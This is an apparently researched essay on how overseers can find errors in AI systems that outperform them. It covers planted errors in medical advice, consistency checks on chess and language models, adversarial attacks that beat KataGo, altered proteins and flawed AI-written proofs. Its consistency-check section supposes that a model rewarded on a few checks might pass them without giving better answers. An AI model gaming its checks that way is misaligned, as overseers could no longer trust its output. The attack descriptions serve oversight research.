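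They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had rated at least 80 out of 100 for confidence. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They recorded 15 features of each answer that a user could see, including its length, readability, hedging, specificity and stated confidence, and trained a classifier on these features to tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A more flexible classifier scored 0.57. The model's stated confidence didn't help, because it averaged nearly 99 on factual questions whether or not the answers were right.

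Three other small models gave scores between 0.54 and 0.64, so the lack of visible signs is not unique to Apple's model, although one of the others left slight traces. However, the answers were short, and a long argument or program has more places where a mistake might show. The experiment also had no human readers. A reader who knows the capital of Australia will reject a wrong answer however confident it sounds, and none of the 15 features measures that kind of knowledge. The result therefore applies best to readers who cannot judge the content, such as someone overseeing a system that knows more than they do.

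Pandey and colleagues had more success when they asked the model each question five times and compared the answers. Agreement among the five answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. Withholding answers when the samples disagreed cut confident errors on factual questions from 57% to 5%, but the model then answered only 28% of those questions.

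### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Reviewers in the experiments so far were asked to judge an AI's output. Doctors who consult a chatbot are mainly trying to reach a diagnosis, and checking its advice is only part of the work. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong advice affects them. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources.

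Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, as given by MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each response came from.

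| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three unaltered ones, the loss in the three altered cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so even this estimate understates the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice.

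However, the comparison group received sound advice rather than no advice, so part of the difference could come from losing useful help instead of being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that included a baseline without AI. The 223 health professionals in it did significantly worse with incorrect AI recommendations than at baseline. The same review notes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a well-argued wrong answer can leave a reviewer worse off than guessing.

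Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI answers. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

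*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up to the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

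The interval is wide, but even a gain of a few points would be valuable for an addition that needs so few resources. The signals help a busy doctor decide where to focus, if the other models detect the error. Those models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, since they might also make the errors that one model makes on its own.

Distrusting AI advice in general would be a poor remedy. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw a specialised AI system's recommendation, and could then change their diagnosis. The system disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of those, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. Of the 104 diagnoses they made after rejecting it, only 32% were correct. The otology professors rejected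 advice more often than the trainees, but were right in only 11 of 26 rejections.

That system was better than the clinicians at this one task, and they did better by deferring to it. Its advice helped to correct 384 diagnoses, while 46 correct diagnoses became wrong. The system had disagreed with the clinician's first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so misleading advice cannot account for most of the losses. The clinicians could not tell which few recommendations to reject. If they had been more sceptical of all the recommendations, they would probably have lost more correct diagnoses than they saved.

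### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Researchers plant errors because they cannot otherwise count the ones that everybody misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them. This showed how often the checker's flags were correct, but not how many mistakes it had missed. To estimate that, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60% of them.

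Planting errors also lets researchers choose at random who sees one, so they can measure the harm that wrong advice causes. Natural errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where people also make mistakes without AI advice, so some of the mistakes people make after wrong advice would have happened anyway. Reviewers are also unlikely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves, so natural errors of this kind may escape notice more often than errors planted in ordinary cases.

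The catch rate for planted errors predicts the rate for natural ones only if the two kinds of error are alike, and researchers rarely know whether they are. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026), and acknowledges that nobody knows how those errors compare with the ones in real papers. Seven were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. The same reviewers might have scored considerably lower on a benchmark with more deletions.

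Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Realistic omissions are hard to create for a test. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A test that used only the successful attempts would consist largely of facts that are easy to delete cleanly, whereas real omissions often leave traces.

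The AI advice in these experiments was also wrong much more often than a good system's would be. The physicians in Pakistan who received wrong advice got it in half of their cases, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. People who meet errors this often may become suspicious, while those who see hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop checking, so catch rates from these experiments could be too high for everyday use.

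Planted errors also haven't been shaped by training on reviewers' verdicts. A researcher who changes a number or a diagnosis has not tried thousands of variations to see which ones get past people. This probably makes planted errors easier to catch, but not always, since the untrained reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment produced some evidence so irrelevant that a careful researcher would never have planted it. Methods for detecting errors may also fail to carry over from one kind of error to the other, as a probe of the model's internal activity did in the same experiment.

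Researchers can plant only errors they understand, which is the greatest difficulty in using these experiments to study narrowly superhuman systems. Dong and colleagues narrowed the range further by excluding planted errors that experts would have needed outside knowledge to identify. One of their videos happened to contain an unplanted error of that kind. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, although cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it.

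## Audits of chess, Go and protein-structure systems

A person who knows too little biology to judge an explanation of meiosis can still tell that something is wrong if the same system gives two explanations that contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find errors in a chess program that plays far better than any person, without planting errors in advance or relying on an expert who knew the right answers. Other researchers have trained a program to find weaknesses in a Go system, or altered proteins so that a model's usual prediction should become wrong. These methods can show that a system makes serious mistakes, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it makes them in ordinary use.

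### Errors without an answer key

Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Anyone can therefore tell before the first match that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues state the general rule with two relations, *P* and *Q*. If some questions *x*₁, …, *xₙ* satisfy *P*, then their true answers *y*₁, …, *yₙ* must satisfy *Q*:

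*P*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *yₙ*).

In the World Cup example, *P* is the condition that the first event cannot happen without the second, and *Q* is the condition that *y*₁ is no greater than *y*₂. The overseer has to be sure of this rule but does not need to know either true answer. If the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong.

The violation also sets a minimum size for the error. Because the two forecasts are 10 points out of order, their errors must add up to at least 10 points, and at least one forecast must be off by 5 or more. But the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. The model may have overestimated Argentina's chance of winning, underestimated its chance of surviving the group, or both. The tournament result wouldn't show which either, since teams with a 40% chance of surviving the group often survive.

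Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is hard to work out. Pandey and colleagues used a very simple version when they asked Apple's model the same question five times.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), assuming best play by both sides. In the main tests it examined 400 positions for each rating, enough for superhuman play. Nobody can say what most of its ratings should be, but the rules of chess determine how some of them must relate to each other. Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

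- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, directions on the board don't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange set-ups, whoever inherits a set-up should also inherit its chances.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves.** If the move that Leela recommends really is the best one, making it should leave the rating roughly where it was.

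For board transformations, they generated 200,000 random eight-piece positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in master games. They compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest difference in Leela's ratings. Each of the other checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The table shows the share of positions where the ratings differed by more than each threshold.

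| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Even a sensible rating changes a little after a recommended move, because the game is closer to its end and less uncertain, so the smallest differences are not blunders. A difference above 0.5 is much more serious, since 0.5 is the gap between a certain draw and an even chance of a draw or a win. Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.5 on about 180 of the random boards and after about 120 of the recommended moves. In each case, at least one of the two ratings was off by more than 0.25.

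One of the worst cases came from a master game. Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. The contradiction alone does not show which estimate was wrong, but a chess player who looks for the checkmate can confirm that the move was a blunder. A consistency check can therefore help an overseer who would not find a mistake unaided but can recognise it once they know where to look.

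More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. When it examined 3,200 positions instead of 400, the rate of differences above 0.1 after recommended moves fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, and the rate of differences above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for bad cases deliberately, using a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and favoured those whose ratings changed most when it turned the board around. It then swapped pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per rating, a random search of 50,000 boards found differences above 0.75 on 0.01% of them. The genetic algorithm found such differences on 0.09% of the same number of boards, and on 0.2% and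 0.08% in two repeat runs. However, only 8.9% of its boards had differences above 0.05, compared with 15.0% in the random search. The gain was therefore confined to serious failures, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. Because the algorithm selected boards for large rating changes, its higher rate doesn't estimate how often Leela errs in a normal game.

A stronger program is not always more consistent. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, that each matched Leela's strength. To match Leela, the version with a modern neural network needed to search about 81,000 positions per rating, while the version with an older, handcrafted formula needed about 4.1 million. The older version was more consistent, with differences above 0.5 after 0.2% of recommended moves, compared with 1.1% for the newer one. Its extra search probably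 explains this, because the older version lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to 81,000 positions, though this limit also made it a much weaker player.

For some simpler games, researchers have computed perfect play, so they can count a program's mistakes directly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a study by Romein and Bal of the board game awari. The two top programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, although experts had assumed they were almost perfect. Their wins against every available opponent had shown only that they were better than the others.

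### Consistency checks on language models

As with chess ratings, nobody knows the right answer when a model makes a forecast. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts that should obey simple rules. For example, the chance that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the chance that they won't must add up to 100%. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

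| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* must equal the chance of *B* times the chance of *A* given *B*, since both products are the chance that *A* and *B* both happen. GPT-4 improved least on this rule, which was the most complex. Both models date from 2023, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the pattern suggests that complex checks may still reveal errors after a model has learned to pass the easy ones.

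Consistency checks can also be useful on tasks where experts disagree about individual answers. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the record worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions, even though reasonable people might disagree about which one was right.

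Passing a check is much weaker evidence that a system is right than failing one is that it is wrong. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four of the chess checks. A forecaster that always answered 50% would satisfy Bayes' rule and the rules about opposites and rewording. Nobody would trust either system, but a more capable one could also pass while being wrong if it applied the same false assumption to every related question, since its answers would then agree with each other.

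This makes consistency a risky training target by itself. Fluri and colleagues tried a milder intervention than training, prompting GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise amounts to only five questions and may be due to chance. Still, making the model better at one check did not make it more consistent in general. A developer who rewarded a handful of checks during training might get a model that passes those checks without giving better answers.

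False alarms are possible when the link between two questions is uncertain. For example, a reworded question may differ slightly in meaning from the original, so a model could be right to answer the two differently. Fluri and colleagues reviewed the rewordings by hand but accept that they may have missed some such differences.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examines models that generate chess games move by move, much as a language model generates text. It tests whether their moves are legal, since an illegal move is an error whatever the best move would have been. On each turn, one of the paper's attacks picks the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply, so the attacker doesn't need to play well.

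### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned the game by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

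An earlier attacker had induced KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting passing, then trained a new attacker, which found what they call the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

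The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays normal Go badly.

People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Without such a trick, even the best players struggle against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to Now Finance's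 *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

### Why average strength hid the flaw

Even Go's exact training reward corrects a mistake only if the mistake affects the result of a training game. In self-play, both sides misjudge the same positions. If one side builds a vulnerable ring of stones, the other also evaluates it as safe and is unlikely to attack it. Without an attack, the error does not affect the result, so training does not correct it.

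Normal games against other opponents would not reveal much either. If the flaw decided one normal game in 10,000, removing it would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But an opponent who can create the same situation in almost every game will win almost every game. Although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

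Extra search helps KataGo, but not enough, because it uses its network to evaluate the positions its search reaches. Looking further ahead often produces more positions that the network gets wrong in the same way. KataGo probably detects the danger only when its search gets close to the capture.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. A network from May 2023 won all 50 games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network, even with the network searching 4,096 positions per move.

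Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tried other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table's figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work. FAR.AI is the research non-profit that employed several of the researchers.

| System under attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by a cyclic attacker |
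|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo was still vulnerable in May 2024, after a further round of repairs that included positions from the latest attacks. The rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that it had got worse since December 2023, because the rows involve different attackers. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, called the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but against deeper search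 it was less effective than the cyclic attacks.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. Each new defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker still defeated the final defender in 42% of games. The attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A person could defend against all of them in much the same way, but what KataGo learned from one version did not carry over well to the next.

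The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo very hard to beat. But finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, so building that collection would take a lot of computation.

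KataGo's developer had suggested that the flaw might come from its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker, so they concluded that self-play was a more likely cause.

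On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release with support for transformers, which it described as stronger than all of KataGo's earlier models. The first transformer networks joined the public training run on 25 August. Their greater strength is not evidence that they lack the flaw, because KataGo was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues found it. The earlier transformer was a separate, weaker program, so its losses don't prove that the new networks are vulnerable either. Finding out whether they are would require training an attacker against them.

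A poor Go player found serious errors in a superhuman one, which is encouraging for overseers. The attacker could do this because every game had a clear result, which showed whether it was making progress. An attacker looking for errors in safety assessments would have no such signal unless someone could already judge the assessments reliably.

### Altered binding sites

Biologists can test a protein model in a similar way, by altering a protein until the model's usual prediction conflicts with basic physics. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 this way. Each predicts the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within two ångströms (0.2 millionths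 of a millimetre) of its measured position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep-learning method.

Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, a molecule with a strong negative charge. Eleven of the protein's amino acids have side chains that touch the ATP. They replaced all 11 in three different ways and asked each system for a new prediction:

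- **Removal.** They substituted glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the contacts that hold the ATP in place disappeared.
- **Packing.** They substituted phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that it filled the space where the ATP had been.
- **Inversion.** They replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity, such as a large one for a small one.

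After removal, all four systems still placed the ATP in much the same way. After packing, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the blocked pocket, while the other two adjusted its position but still tended to place it in that area. The systems also kept it in the original site after inversion. Some predictions contained overlapping atoms, which a simple automatic check could detect, but others had no such obvious fault.

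The systems had seen CDK2 with ATP during training, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to a drug-like molecule that was in none of the training sets. Three of the four systems predicted the molecule's original position correctly, and all three still placed it close to that position after every alteration.

Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of CDK2 to find out whether the molecules should still bind. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% after removal, and 0% after packing or inversion. A system that still predicts binding after removal may therefore be partly right, so the removal test is weak evidence of error. The packing and inversion results are much stronger evidence, though they depend on the simulations being accurate.

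Masters and colleagues then made the same alterations to 285 proteins with known binding positions and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78% were correct for the original proteins. After the alterations, 42% to 52% still placed the molecule in its original position, so a high confidence score gave little protection against this kind of mistake. But the published simulations do not cover these 285 proteins, and some of these proteins may still bind their molecules after the changes. The audit relies on a strong physical expectation rather than a logical rule like the one in the World Cup example.

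A model can also be wrong to move a molecule out of its binding pocket. In another test, Masters and colleagues gradually added methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen, to glucose, which should weaken its binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first addition, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulations, the glucose was still bound 81% of the time at that stage, down from 91%. Binding fell to 6% only after the second addition, so Chai-1 probably moved the glucose too early. Boltz-1 made the opposite mistake and kept the glucose near its original site after every addition.

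Most of the systems search databases for related proteins and use what they find as evidence. Masters and colleagues suggest that this is why the systems respond so little to altered proteins. If a few amino acids in a long chain are changed, the search will probably return the same relatives, so the system receives much the same evidence and makes much the same prediction. A benchmark of natural proteins may not expose this reliance on related proteins, because they often do bind molecules in the same place.

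Many users want to know how a single mutation changes a protein's structure. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with measured structures of proteins before and after a single mutation. For the mutations that distorted a protein most, AlphaFold 3 failed to reproduce the distortion. It did worse than a baseline that used only the normal variation between repeated measurements of the original protein. A researcher who asks how a harmful mutation reshapes a protein could therefore receive a plausible structure that is close to the healthy version.

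## Errors found in AI-written mathematics

Once someone has found a mistake in a proof, confirming it is much easier than confirming that a predicted protein structure is wrong, which requires a laboratory measurement or a long simulation. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, estimates that confirming a mistake takes a few minutes, while certifying a whole paper could take weeks.

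Mathematics is also one of the clearest examples of AI systems outperforming their overseers. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, in papers that look much like the specialists' own. Nobody planted the mistakes in these papers, so studying them avoids the main problem with planted errors.

Such mistakes can be small and easy to miss. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a flawed proof of an olympiad problem. One lemma shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, but a reader concentrating on the overall argument could easily accept the inference.

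### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), which cites the repository's history file, one manuscript had a sign error, +1 instead of −1, that invalidated one of its arguments and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, on eight-dimensional objects called abelian eightfolds, was dated 18 September, so OpenAI had over two weeks to find a problem with it before publication.

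OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an old citation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), from November, also reports three withdrawals and 14 revisions in the first days after the release.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which leaves about 216 without one. OpenAI warned in its notes, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

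Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and adding the revisions brings the figure to 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because the three withdrawals came from a single mistake and some of the 14 revisions may not have involved a mathematical error. More importantly, the count includes only problems that someone noticed within about a day. The paper on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis alone is 199 pages long, and few people could have read it carefully in that time.

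The count is also weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes when it attempts a problem. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model may have written many wrong proofs for the other problems, and OpenAI could have discarded them before anyone outside the company saw them. Outsiders can't check this because only ten of the published proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

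Experts could estimate the error rate by refereeing a random sample of the 216 results that had no formal proof. Suppose they read 60 and found nothing wrong. If they never missed an error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 216 results, or about ten, were flawed. If they missed half of the flawed results they read, the limit would rise to about 10%, or roughly 21 results.

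An error rate per paper would also understate the damage one mistake can do. The model's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a fatal error, the proof of the main result would have about a 14% chance of failing. A referee who checked only the 62-page paper could miss a fatal error in the other two.

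How quickly people find the remaining errors depends on who is willing to look for them. An association of professional mathematicians responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and objecting that nobody had asked for the work. If many specialists follow that advice, the number of known errors could stay low because fewer people are checking.

### Proofs that experts have graded

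Graded samples give better evidence because experts examine every answer, but this takes so much skilled work that the samples are small. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

Those problems came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose research questions whose answers they have found but not published. For the second batch, the organisers released AI-written proofs with expert referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues turned 16 of these proofs into a test for automatic checkers. The experts had marked 24 errors in 13 of the 16.

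That is a very high share, but 16 proofs are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of flawed proofs could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%, and they were not random, since the set leaves out some of the systems that took part. The set is more useful for studying the kinds of errors experts find than for comparing AI systems.

A larger grading, from January 2026, covers problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran an AI system on 700 problems that an online database listed as open, and used an automatic checker to discard the less promising answers. People then graded 200 of the remaining answers:

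| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row contain valid proofs but don't solve the intended problem. Erdős often stated problems briefly, and some statements have a reading that makes them trivial. A system can prove the trivial version without making any mistake in its reasoning. A grader who checked only whether each step follows would have counted 63 successes instead of 13.

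AI systems have improved so much since January that these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The problems were also unusually hard, and most had no known solution for the system to draw on. But more than two thirds of the answers were wrong even after passing an automatic check.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these gradings. The challenge ran in July and August 2026, and its organisers asked participants to prove formulas for constants such as π. Eight of the ten problems had unpublished proofs, and two were open conjectures. The organisers received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code.

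Experts graded 137 written proofs for the eight solved problems as correct, partial or having major issues. Each verdict applied to at most 39.4% of the proofs, so at least 60% were not fully correct, though some of those had only a minor gap. But one open conjecture received a correct formal proof, and a participant with no higher mathematical education found a simpler solution to one problem than the organisers had.

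Because anyone could enter, these results depend on the participants as well as the AI systems they used. They are most useful for showing how a true conclusion can make an invalid proof hard to notice. For example, anyone can check a formula for π by computing both sides to many decimal places. Agreement is good evidence that the formula is true, but it doesn't show whether the submitted proof is valid.

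The few withdrawals among OpenAI's manuscripts are compatible with the much higher failure rates in the graded samples. OpenAI used a newer model and published results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried, and many of those results had been checked in Lean. Experts had also read every proof in the graded samples, while most of the 722 manuscripts had been public for only a day when OpenAI made its corrections.

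### What a formal proof guarantees

According to Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "*A*" and "if *A*, then *B*". Mathematicians hardly ever write this way, because they leave out steps that other specialists can fill in.

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions, regardless of the proof's length or author. This is the strongest check available on the work of a system that reasons better than its overseers.

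People still have to check what was proved. Sorani and colleagues had a Lean expert inspect three things in each formal submission:

- The code had to compile, which is the part a computer can confirm.
- It could not take important steps for granted. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author leave out a proof and continue, and an author can also add the missing claim as an axiom.
- The definitions and the final statement had to match the problem.

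A computer can search for "sorry" and list the axioms, so the main task left for people is to check that the formal statement matches the problem, which can be harder than it looks. In Lean, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, which include no negatives, so a statement that uses subtraction can mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. A theorem can also be trivially true because its assumptions contradict each other, so that it applies to nothing.

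A formal statement is harder to check when more of it is new. The formal statement of OpenAI's result on the weaker Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Many mathematicians rely on that definition, so a specialist can check the statement quickly even though the written paper is 199 pages long. A result about an obscure object might need many new definitions, each of which could be subtly wrong. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

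A proof checker such as Lean would probably have caught the sign error in the withdrawn manuscripts if the argument had to derive the sign. But if someone had entered +1 as an assumption or in a definition, the checker could have accepted everything built on it.

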